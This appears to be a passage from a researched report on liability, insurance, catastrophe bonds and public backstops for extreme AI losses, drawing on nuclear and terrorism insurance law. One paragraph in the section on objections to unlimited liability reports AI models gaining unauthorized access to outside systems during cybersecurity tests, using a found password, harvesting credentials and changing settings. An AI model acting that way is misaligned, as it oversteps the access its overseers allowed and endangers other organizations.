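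In the example above, the provider does not pay for $900 million of expected harm each year. Suppose it also has a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. A punitive award of $45 billion after each such accident would restore the missing incentive, because its expected yearly cost would be $900 million ($45 billion divided by 50). The provider could afford the award, so the safety program would become worth buying.

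Weil's second proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance, with the minimum coverage rising as their models become more dangerous. A developer would have to persuade an insurer, whose own money would be at stake, to cover it. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that this could help because an insurer gains from any reduction in risk after it sells a policy, which gives it reason to monitor its customers and even fund safety research.

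But the premium itself might be a weak incentive. Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover, and a catastrophe caused by the provider would use up all of it. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected payout is $20 million a year. If investors want an 8% return on the $20 billion of capital set aside to cover the loss, that adds $1.6 billion a year to the premium. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would reduce the premium by only $10 million, or less than 1%, because the insurer would still need the same capital. Insurers would have more influence by inspecting models and refusing to cover unsafe ones than by offering discounts.

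### Objections to unlimited liability

Weil's punitive damages work only if smaller accidents happen first, and often enough. If the smaller accident had a yearly chance of 1 in 500, the award would have to be $450 billion, and the provider would again be unable to pay. Such accidents must be at least nine times as frequent as the catastrophe in this example, and 99 times as frequent for a $10 trillion loss. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that build up gradually and fails if a danger appears without warning.

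US constitutional law is a second obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident caused $50 million of harm, a multiple of nine would allow $450 million, a hundredth of the $45 billion that deterrence requires. The Court has sometimes counted potential harm, but in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. That would exclude almost all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe.

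Courts would also have to decide what counts as a near miss. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. One expert might testify that such a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and another that it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The proper award would differ a thousandfold depending on which expert the court believed.

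Insurers object that unlimited liability makes insurance harder to obtain. Larger and less predictable awards make a claim more likely to reach the policy limit, although an insurer with a $1 billion limit loses no more on a $2 trillion award than on a $2 billion one. Punitive damages for harm that never happened would be especially hard to price from past claims. Some states, including New York and California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states, the developer would pay them from its own assets, so they would give its insurer no extra reason to monitor it.

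The objection is stronger against compulsory insurance. If the law required $100 billion of cover and the market offered $10 billion, no developer could comply, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Someone who thinks an uninsurable model should stay off the market may welcome that result, but insurers might refuse cover for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, such as a shortage of capital after a bad hurricane season. Limiting the requirement to what insurers can supply would avoid an accidental ban but leave most of an extreme loss uncovered.

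Neither side of this dispute has much evidence from AI, but insurers clearly have an interest in the law. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI, Sellers (2026) suggested in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers.

### Losses that money cannot repair

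Insurance moves money from people who escaped a disaster to people harmed by it. It needs a payer that has survived, a claimant who can receive the payment, and courts and banks that still work. Larger limits, captives and compulsory cover all depend on these conditions.

An insurer can fail even if an AI catastrophe doesn't affect it directly, because it keeps its money in bonds, shares and property, whose value depends on the rest of the economy. Suppose a reinsurer has $300 billion of assets, of which $200 billion is set aside for claims it already expects and $100 billion is capital. If an AI catastrophe reduces the value of its assets by 20%, it loses $60 billion, or more than half its capital, before it has paid any new claims.

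Deaths quickly push losses beyond private capital. US agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, a disaster that killed a million people and left over 99.9% of humanity alive would be a loss of $13 trillion, more than 16 times the capital of the world's reinsurers. Courts could award the families less, but money would not compensate the dead. If most of the people harmed died, along with their relatives, few claimants would be left.

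Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, The State of AI observed that securities law is built on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial. Insurance contracts rest on the same assumption. A bigger fund would be useless after human extinction because nobody would be left to draw on it. Liability and insurance can reduce the chance of such a loss only by changing what companies do beforehand, for example by imposing a large award after a near miss or by stopping a release that no insurer will cover.

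## How US law shares nuclear and terrorism losses

Two US statutes set in advance who pays for certain disasters that private insurers would not cover alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at nuclear power plants, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) covers terrorist attacks. Under both, private insurers pay the first part of a loss. Beyond that, Price-Anderson requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute, while under TRIA the Treasury pays most of the remaining loss and later collects money from businesses that buy insurance.

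### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, utilities were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover to remove that risk. Congress therefore capped the industry's liability for an accident. At first, private insurance covered $60 million of the capped amount, and the government promised to pay the remaining $500 million. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's promise for large reactors with charges on the industry.

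The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement for nuclear accidents. Each plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most the market offers. If damages from an accident exceed that amount, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. A 5% surcharge could add about $7.9 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance, shared payments and surcharge total about $16.3 billion.

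The owners' liability ends there. Congress would have to decide whether to pay anything more, and the act names no source for the money. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $30 billion of harm to the public:

| Source of money | Most it can pay | Payment for a $30 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the damaged plant | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
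| Surcharge | $7.9 million for each of 95 reactors | $0.8 billion |
| Congress, if it agrees | No fixed amount | Up to $13.7 billion |

An owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the full charge would take nearly seven years to collect, and victims would wait a long time for some of the money.

The act also channels liability to reactor owners, who must assume all liability to the public no matter who caused the accident. After a severe release, they must also waive most of their legal defenses. If a faulty valve caused the accident, the victims would not need to prove that its maker was careless. All other property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents. Insurers therefore have no silent nuclear exposure in their ordinary business and can add up what they might owe through the nuclear pool.

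The worst US nuclear accident so far, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost insurers little. Private insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, of the $140 million they had available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The payments covered living expenses for evacuated families, lost wages for more than 600 people and families, and a class action settlement. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

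No US accident has led to retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how reliably owners would pay them. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 study by Congress's audit office, examined reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies are not normally responsible for their debts. Owners might also lack the money to pay. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. If US regulators reacted the same way, owners would lose their electricity income just as the premiums fell due.

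Fukushima also suggests that the cap is low. Harm to the public there exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. For a similar US accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, the cap would be $47.8 billion, because the calculation applies the retrospective charge once for each damaged reactor. Each owner would then owe almost $500 million for every reactor it had.

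Price-Anderson mainly relaxes the criterion of a bounded maximum loss. Losses from a nuclear accident have no natural limit, so the law sets one. Retrospective premiums also avoid most of the cost of capital. If insurers had to hold the industry's $15.8 billion in advance, and investors wanted an 8% annual return, the cost would be about $13 million per reactor per year. The average premium for a whole site was about $1.5 million in 2025.

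### How terrorism cover disappeared

Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001 (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Much of that cover came from policies that did not mention terrorism, and insurers charged little or nothing for it.

The attacks of September 11 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers bore most of it. The attacks also changed insurers' view of terrorism risk, though the risk itself may not have changed much. When many reinsurance treaties came up for renewal on January 1, 2002, reinsurers excluded terrorism. Insurers, who could no longer pass the risk on, asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism from their own policies, and most states agreed within months.

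The withdrawal affected businesses that had suffered no damage. Lenders often want terrorism cover before they finance a large building, so projects without it could stall. In aviation, the US government had grounded flights for security reasons before insurers canceled most of the airlines' liability cover for war and terrorism, and governments quickly replaced that cover. Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aviation, but the aviation claim is too strong.

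Trout and colleagues fear a similar sequence after an AI catastrophe. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars of lost output, partly because insurers would suddenly withdraw cover. The estimate of lost output is speculative, but the withdrawal is plausible because many insurers already have AI exclusions approved and ready to use.

### Who pays for a terrorist attack

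Congress passed TRIA in November 2002 to bring the cover back. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers need not buy it, and in return the Treasury pays part of the losses. The terms work as follows:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism. Its insured losses must exceed $5 million.
2. Federal payments begin only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year.
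3. Each insurer first pays a deductible, equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance that TRIA covers.
4. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
5. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. Congress would decide what to do about the rest.
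6. The Treasury later recovers money through a surcharge on commercial policies.

The $200 million trigger can leave a small insurer exposed. If a bombing in one town caused $150 million of losses and a single local insurer had covered every damaged building, that insurer would receive no federal money and might fail.

Suppose a certified attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, spread equally over ten insurers that each collect $5 billion a year in the relevant premiums. Each insurer's deductible is $1 billion, so together they pay the first $10 billion. Of the remaining $20 billion, the Treasury pays $16 billion and the insurers pay $4 billion.

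The surcharge depends on the industry retention, which is the amount the private sector is meant to bear. The retention was $37.5 billion in 2019 and is now the average of insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. If the total loss is smaller than that amount, the retention equals the loss. If insurers have paid less than the retention, the Treasury must collect 140% of the difference from commercial policyholders. In this example the difference is $16 billion, so policyholders pay $22.4 billion, including businesses that were nowhere near the attack or had declined terrorism cover.

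The result for taxpayers is very different after a larger attack. The second column below assumes the same ten insurers and an industry retention of $50 billion.

| | $30 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Insurers' 20% share | $4 billion | $18 billion |
| Treasury's 80% share | $16 billion | $72 billion |
| Compulsory surcharges afterwards | $22.4 billion | $30.8 billion |
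| Treasury's final position, before interest | Gains $6.4 billion | Loses $41.2 billion, unless it chooses to recover more |

For moderately large attacks, then, the Treasury is closer to a lender than an insurer, and it lends on terms that favor the Treasury. It provides a subsidy only for the very largest attacks.

Terrorism meets the criterion of assessable probability poorly, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. TRIA relaxes that criterion for the top layer of losses. The Treasury charges nothing in advance, so insurers don't have to estimate the probability of a $100 billion attack before selling a policy. They still have to price their deductibles and their 20% share, so they use models and limit how many buildings they cover in one district.

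TRIA, which Congress has renewed four times, expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 on June 29, 2026 to extend it to 2034, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The House bill would also raise the loss needed for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on September 28 without a recorded vote, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. The two bills differ and must be reconciled. The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, notes that sponsors also offered the Senate bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill. We found no record of final enactment as of early December 2026, but the votes suggest that renewal is very likely.

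### Subsidy and moral hazard

Critics of Price-Anderson call the liability cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for harm above it. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of a severe accident, which is hard to know. Suppose such an accident would cause $90 billion of harm, about $74 billion of it above the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of one each year, the free cover is worth about $740,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it is worth $7.4 million, several times what a typical site pays for its private insurance.

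The cap may also weaken owners' incentive to be careful. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same retrospective premium as an owner a thousand miles away. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident each year, a company with one reactor can expect to pay an average of about $1,700 a year for its own accidents and about $156,000 a year for accidents at the other 94. By this measure, retrospective premiums give a company much more reason to care about safety at other plants than to run its own plant well.

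Supporters of the Price-Anderson Act argue that a company that might have to pay for its neighbor's accident has an interest in strict inspections. Shortly after Three Mile Island, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Premium refunds also give owners a reason to prevent accidents. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Price-Anderson Act* an industry credit rating plan, under which insurers return part of the premiums when claims stay low.

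The charges only partly explain this monitoring. Owners were already subject to them before the accident but set up the institute only afterward, when they also feared that a second accident would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

An owner has other reasons to be careful with its own reactor. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the owner must then clean it up. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for that work at each site, a rule it introduced after Three Mile Island. The NRC can also order an unsafe plant to close. An AI provider that releases a faulty model has much less to lose in this respect, because it can restore the previous version.

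Congress went further for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, allowing the government to cover their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. This removes nearly all the financial incentive for safety that liability would create. The law instead relies on fines for safety violations and criminal penalties for knowing and willful ones. For nonprofit contractors, the fines cannot exceed their management fees. A public backstop need not lead to carelessness if someone inspects operators and penalizes violations in the insurer's place.

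The main argument against TRIA is that free federal reinsurance keeps the private reinsurance market small. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, cites Steve Ellis of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, who says that insurers have collected terrorism premiums for over a decade without payouts. The lack of payouts is weak evidence on its own, because premiums for a rare disaster should exceed claims in almost every year. Ellis makes a stronger point when he says that a private market would grow if the Treasury stopped giving reinsurance away. A private reinsurer has to charge for its capital, so it cannot compete with free coverage.

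TRIA's free layer also affects how much care businesses take in deciding where to build and how well to guard their buildings. If the Treasury covers much of the worst case at no charge, a landmark tower in a likely target city costs less to insure than its risk warrants. Insurers' deductibles reduce this effect but don't eliminate it.

Supporters answer that without the program, very little terrorism cover would be available. *Kennedy, McCormick, bipartisan colleagues introduce bill to extend terrorism risk insurance program* (Office of Senator Kennedy, 2026) points to a brief lapse after the program expired at the end of 2014, when terrorism cover "effectively became unavailable." But the lapse lasted less than two weeks and most people expected Congress to end it, so insurers had neither the time nor a reason to build a replacement. The growth in cover since 2002 is better evidence for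 the program. The broker Marsh found that about a quarter of its large US clients bought terrorism insurance in 2003 and about 60% did by the end of the decade, though memories of the attacks and falling prices probably contributed.

### What AI lacks

CSIS likens the accumulation risk from foundation models to terrorism and wants Congress to prepare a backstop for it. But the nuclear and terrorism statutes both rely on facts about those risks that do not hold for AI.

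Price-Anderson applies to a known set of licensed sites. The United States has 94 operating reactors, and the NRC knows each one's location, owner and insurance coverage. An owner that refused to pay its share could lose its license. No regulator has a comparable list of AI deployers, and deploying AI requires no license. The large AI providers are easy to count, but there are too few to share a loss in the same way. Three providers paying $158 million each would raise $474 million, less than one nuclear site's private insurance. To match the nuclear industry's $15.8 billion, each would have to pay more than $5 billion, and the provider at fault might already be bankrupt.

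Retrospective premiums also depend on most of the payers surviving the accident. One reactor's failure does not normally damage the others, but a weakness that several providers' models share could hit every contributor at the same time.

TRIA applies only if an official certifies the event. The Treasury has never certified a bombing, even though a bombing has a date, a place and a perpetrator with a motive. Hermann (2026), writing for the Casualty Actuarial Society, asks whether the certification rules can work for a catastrophic cyberattack. Merck's and FedEx's losses from NotPetya, for example, would probably not have qualified, because TRIA requires an attempt to coerce the American public or influence the US government, and Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine.

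A faulty model update is harder still, because there may be no attacker and no agreed date on which the losses began. TRIA also excludes most professional liability insurance, where many claims over a model's bad advice would fall.

Both statutes are designed for losses where the harm and the money are mostly in one country. American reactor owners would mainly compensate American victims, and American policyholders would pay the surcharge for a terrorist attack. The United States has joined a treaty that provides extra international money for nuclear accidents, but the NRC puts the amount for a US accident at only about $57 million.

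AI providers sell the same models around the world. If one faulty update harmed businesses in the US, Germany and Japan, Congress would have to decide whether a US fund should pay the foreign claims, and other governments would have to decide whether to contribute. If American businesses had downloaded a free model from a Chinese developer, a charge on US providers would raise nothing from that developer.

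## Proposals for insuring the extreme AI losses

Private insurers are unlikely to cover much of an AI catastrophe that costs more than $50 billion, and no statute specifies who would pay the rest. Researchers and insurers have proposed a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, pools of deployers or insurers, catastrophe bonds and a federal backstop. The proposals differ in how much money they could add, what would trigger a payment and whether they would make AI companies more careful.

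Many of the people behind these proposals have a stake in the outcome. Trout and colleagues discuss mutuals, bonds and a backstop as parts of one solution. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, and his co-authors include staff of the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali. A backstop would let such companies sell more cover while the government bore the worst losses. Gregory Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS supports a similar backstop, but this support is not fully independent because the nonprofit Fathom paid for the paper and one of Trout's co-authors is from Fathom. Leung and colleagues declare no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

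### Six structures compared

Leung and colleagues compare six structures by the insurability criterion each one relaxes. They expect the structures to form in the order listed in the table.

| Structure | What it relaxes | What would trigger it | Risk of carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnities from providers | Part of the uncertainty about legal costs | A claim under the provider's contract | Low, if customers follow the provider's terms |
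| Deployers using several providers | Independence | An outage, a notice of a fault or a failed switching test | Low, if the second provider is a real substitute |
| Captive or mutual pool | Affordable premium | Members' claims for agreed kinds of AI incident | Moderate |
| Reinsurance pool | Independence and affordable premium | Total claims from a named provider incident | Moderate |
| Catastrophe bond | Limits of insurers' own capital | An outage, rollback, suspension or total of claims | Low, but the bond may miss the actual loss |
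| Government backstop | Affordable premium for the largest losses | Official certification and a loss threshold | Highest |

Indemnities and the use of several providers are already common, because companies can write them into ordinary contracts. Neither adds insurance money.

### A mutual owned by AI developers

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Trout and colleagues suggest one for the few companies at the frontier of AI development, modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which belongs to nuclear plant operators. It could work as follows:

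1. Each developer pays in capital and a yearly premium, and receives a policy for named catastrophes.
2. The mutual's engineers, some of them on loan from members, inspect each member's models and safeguards. They set its premium accordingly and can demand changes as a condition of cover.
3. The mutual keeps most of the risk and buys reinsurance for the rest.
4. If a member's model causes a covered catastrophe, the mutual pays the victims up to the policy limit.
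5. If the mutual runs short, it charges its members more. After years without claims, it returns the surplus to them.

Trout (2025) proposes that the law require each frontier developer to carry about $2 billion of such cover. Insurers told him that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but he expects them not to offer much more than $500 million. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, or at most 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Leading developers could therefore afford the cover if insurers offered it.

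Trout proposes that if developers fail to agree on a mutual, regulators should make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association. The association would charge higher premiums, which would push developers to form the mutual. He would also bar developers from using their own captives to meet the insurance requirement, because otherwise the largest companies would insure themselves and leave smaller ones with nobody to pool with.

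A mutual charges lower premiums because it has no outside shareholders to pay. Part of this saving is offset by the return members could have earned by investing their capital elsewhere.

The harder problem is that a mutual needs members whose losses are largely unrelated. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss that uses up a $2 billion policy. If those losses are independent, two or more happen in the same year about once in 1,000 years. The mutual can then back all five policies with about $2 billion, or $400 million from each member, whereas a developer backing its own policy would need the full $2 billion.

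If half of each member's risk comes from a cause they all share, such as an attack that works on every company's models, then about once in 200 years all five will need their full cover at the same time. The mutual would owe $10 billion and have only a fifth of it. To pay every claim, it would need $2 billion from each member, the same amount each would have needed alone. Even if only a tenth of the risk is shared, this would happen about once in 1,000 years.

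Developers face similar hazards, and they would suffer financially at the same time. Trout and colleagues expect that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage every frontier developer's reputation, which they see as a reason for the industry to police itself. That shared damage is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the members' money, because the mutual would be asking them for extra payments just as they were losing customers.

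A mutual could therefore spread the cost of accidents specific to one developer, such as the theft of a model, but not the cost of hazards that all developers share. The better argument for a mutual is that it could improve safety. Trout finds that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. Members understand one another's technology, and they all gain from safety research that no single company would fund.

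This argument has two weaknesses. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a mutual that insured every frontier developer could hold down claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The nuclear precedent is also inexact, because NEIL mainly insures operators' own plants and lost output, while American Nuclear Insurers, which has outside shareholders, covers harm to the public.

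A proposal published by Lawfare would go further by making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the company at fault could not pay. It is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), shared liability might lead developers to set up mutual insurers on their own, as many of the largest US law firms have done.

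The other developers would pay only after the company at fault had run out of money, so that company would have as much incentive to be careful as before, and its rivals would have a reason to watch it. But the rule could bankrupt the whole industry. In the earlier trillion-dollar example, about $760 billion remained unpaid. If four surviving developers with $100 billion each paid everything they had, $360 billion would still be unpaid.

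### Pools of deployers and pools of insurers

Deployers could also insure one another. US businesses in the same line of work can already own a liability insurer together, known as a risk retention group. Leung and colleagues consider such groups plausible in sectors whose members use AI in similar ways. Each group would cover its members' ordinary losses itself and buy reinsurance for larger ones. Shipowners have shared liabilities through mutual clubs for about 170 years, and the clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

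One faulty update can affect every hospital that uses the same model, whereas ships usually sink one at a time. Suppose 200 hospitals form a pool, each with a $1 million policy and a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The pool would expect to pay $2 million a year, but a single failure at the model provider that led to full claims from half the members would cost $100 million.

An insurance pool formed by companies that deploy AI models could make ordinary errors cheaper to insure, but it would pass losses from a failure at a shared model provider to reinsurers, who already struggle to cover them. The pool's main advantage is that it could require members to keep detailed logs and test a backup model, and could limit how many of them depend on one provider.

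In a reinsurance pool, insurers pay part of their premiums into a common fund, which pays out when their combined claims from one provider incident pass a threshold. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional IRA led reinsurers to withdraw from terrorism risk in London. Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018.

Leung and colleagues say a reinsurance pool relaxes the independence criterion, which seems to overstate its effect. If ten insurers' customers all rely on one model, pooling effectively turns the insurers into one larger insurer with the same correlated losses. The pool also creates no new capital. If reinsurers will risk only 5% of their capital on a single AI event, the most they could cover is still $35–40 billion. Pool Re can promise more than its members could because the British Treasury backs it.

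A compulsory pool could also make it harder for an insurer with too little capital to undercut a careful one. That insurer would lose most of its advantage if every insurer had to buy the same cover for provider events from the pool. Insurers would also have to report their exposure. A voluntary pool would attract mainly the insurers with the most to lose. Leung and colleagues add that membership is hard to define, and almost every commercial insurer now has customers that use AI.

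### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. A company set up for the purpose sells the bond and holds the proceeds in safe assets. The sponsor, usually an insurer or reinsurer, pays the investors a regular return. The investors get their money back when the bond ends unless the defined disaster happens, in which case the sponsor receives some or all of it.

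A catastrophe bond is fully collateralized, meaning that the full amount it might have to pay is already in an account. The sponsor therefore need not worry that the disaster will also bankrupt whoever owes it money, a real concern after an AI catastrophe. But full collateral requires much more cash. A reinsurer can back ten unrelated $500 million risks with roughly $500 million of capital, while ten bonds of that size require $5 billion. Investors can spread their own risk by buying small pieces of many bonds, but together they must still provide the full $5 billion.

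Partly for this reason, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. The insurer Beazley sponsored what it calls the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023 (Araullo, *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*). The main market for such bonds grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best cited in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. By comparison, Artemis put all outstanding catastrophe bonds at $67.6 billion in late November 2026. Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market* gives an estimate of $123 billion for all insurance-linked investments at the end of 2025, but that money already covers hurricanes, earthquakes and other risks.

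AM Best expects the cyber market to grow only modestly because ordinary reinsurance is plentiful. S&P analysts quoted by Artemis think two early sponsors, Axis Capital and Swiss Re, are unlikely to renew.

Investors charge more for unfamiliar risks. On Beazley's latest cyber bond they receive 5.1 to 8.5 times the expected loss, compared with an average of about 3 times for property bonds in 2025. Beazley paid 10.5 to 11.3 times in 2024. AM Best thinks the price may have fallen because sponsors have told investors more about the policies they hold and how they model them. AI developers might have to be similarly open.

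*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes how a bond for AI catastrophes might work, assuming an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year and a total return to investors of 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350–500 million of cover. If investors instead required 11 times the expected loss, as Beazley paid in 2024, the same $50 million would support only about $227 million. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would cover at most a tenth of a $50 billion loss.

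The price of such a bond depends heavily on how likely investors think the disaster is. In the earlier pool of 1,000 deployers, the insurer needed about $490 million to survive a provider event with a yearly chance of 0.2%. At the multiples on Beazley's latest bond, investors would provide that sum for $5–8 million a year, or $5,000–8,300 per policy, while holding its own capital would cost the insurer about $40,000 per policy. The bond estimate is probably too low, since investors tend to want higher multiples for very rare losses. If investors put the chance at 2%, the bond would cost ten times as much, or $50,000–83,000 per policy, which is more than the insurer would spend holding its own capital.

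AI Frontiers proposes tying each developer's bond payments to an independent index of its safety practices, with the aim of also making developers safer. The incentive looks weak at this scale. If a bad score raised a developer's rate from 10% to 14% on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, while frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Audits and disclosures that investors require before buying the bonds might have more effect.

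An AI bond would also be harder to sell than a hurricane bond. Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause a sharp fall in technology shares, so investors who held both the bond and those shares would lose on both at once. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

A developer might also need an insurer to act as a go-between. The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, explains that Bermuda's rules, which govern about 85% of this market, let the companies that issue such bonds sell only reinsurance. In January 2026 Bermuda's regulator proposed a new class of company that could deal directly with large businesses.

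### Why the trigger is so hard to write

Many catastrophe bonds use a parametric trigger, which pays when a measurement passes a set level, whatever the actual loss. This makes payment fast, but the measurement may not reflect the damage. In 2024, Hurricane Beryl caused significant damage in Jamaica, but the country's $150 million bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure did not meet the threshold. The same bond paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

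The closest precedent for insuring extreme AI losses is cover for cloud outages. A one-year, $35 million bond called Cumulus Re protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against long outages at Amazon, Microsoft or Google data centers in certain US and European regions. Investors bought it at 93% of its face value, according to Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026), so they earn about 7.5% if no qualifying outage occurs.

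Earlier versions of the bond reportedly required an outage of more than 24 hours to pay out. Amazon took almost 15 hours to restore all its services in October 2025, and Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025) reports that they were completely unavailable for only about two and a half hours. Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* confirms that the bond paid nothing in its first two years. The outage may still have cost insurers as much as $581 million, according to an estimate cited by the Casualty Actuarial Society.

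A bond that pays only for outages at an AI provider could miss larger losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers of one model. Each policy pays $200 for every hour of downtime after the first eight and also covers clients' claims over the model's mistakes. The insurer sponsors a $100 million bond that pays in full if the provider is down for more than 48 hours. If the model stayed online but made mistakes that led to claims across many policies, the bond would pay nothing, even if those claims exceeded the losses from a long outage.

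| What happens | Insurer owes | Bond pays | Insurer's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider is down for 60 hours | $104 million | $100 million | $4 million |
| The provider is down for 47 hours | $78 million | Nothing | $78 million |
| An update causes subtle errors for three weeks, and 4% of deployers face claims averaging $750,000 | $300 million | Nothing | $300 million |

The subtle fault costs the insurer nearly three times as much as the 60-hour outage, yet the provider's service never stops. If the insurer had counted on the bond and held less capital, it could fail.

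Leung and colleagues list other triggers, but bonds using two of them would have paid out for events that caused no known insured loss. A bond triggered by a rollback would have paid when OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, and one triggered by a suspension would have paid when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in 2026. A developer that sponsored a rollback bond could even collect by withdrawing its own update.

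A trigger based on total claims would follow losses more closely. Artemis' *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* describes a $67.5 million bond from 2026, the first to cover US terrorism, whose payout depends on the insurance industry's total loss. A similar bond for AI would require someone to decide which claims a model had caused. Claims over bad advice can also take years to arrive, while the terrorism bond lasts less than two years and Cumulus Re lasts one.

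AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measured technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This would prevent some mistaken payments, but it would not help with a fault that nobody had measured, and investors might wait years for their money.

Existing cyber bonds may not fill the gap. In July 2026 the investment firm Man Group pointed out that these bonds have high thresholds that apply to each event separately, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. Man Group was reassuring investors worried about AI-enabled hacking, but the same terms mean that many medium-sized attacks could cost insurers a great deal without triggering a payment.

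### A federal backstop in stages

Only a government could credibly promise hundreds of billions of dollars. Allen's CSIS paper urges Congress to prepare a backstop but not to rush it into force. His recommendations amount to four stages:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology builds a database of AI incidents. Companies report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, while the law requires them to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
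2. State insurance commissioners compile the AI exclusions they have approved into a national map of what businesses cannot insure.
3. Congress defines the trigger. The statute specifies which failures of foundation models count, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies the event.
4. Private insurers pay the first layer of a loss and the AI industry pays the second. The government pays only what remains.

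Allen's layers include about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. He takes these rough sizes from Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their own sketch illustrative. The $500 million is also the amount of cover each US nuclear plant buys. If the industry fund were $30 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would leave $69.5 billion for the government to cover. Five developers financing the fund equally would each have to contribute $6 billion.

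The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that these proposals are necessary. In May 2026 they predicted that worries about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted," because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as one did for cyber risk. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay and will cost nothing.

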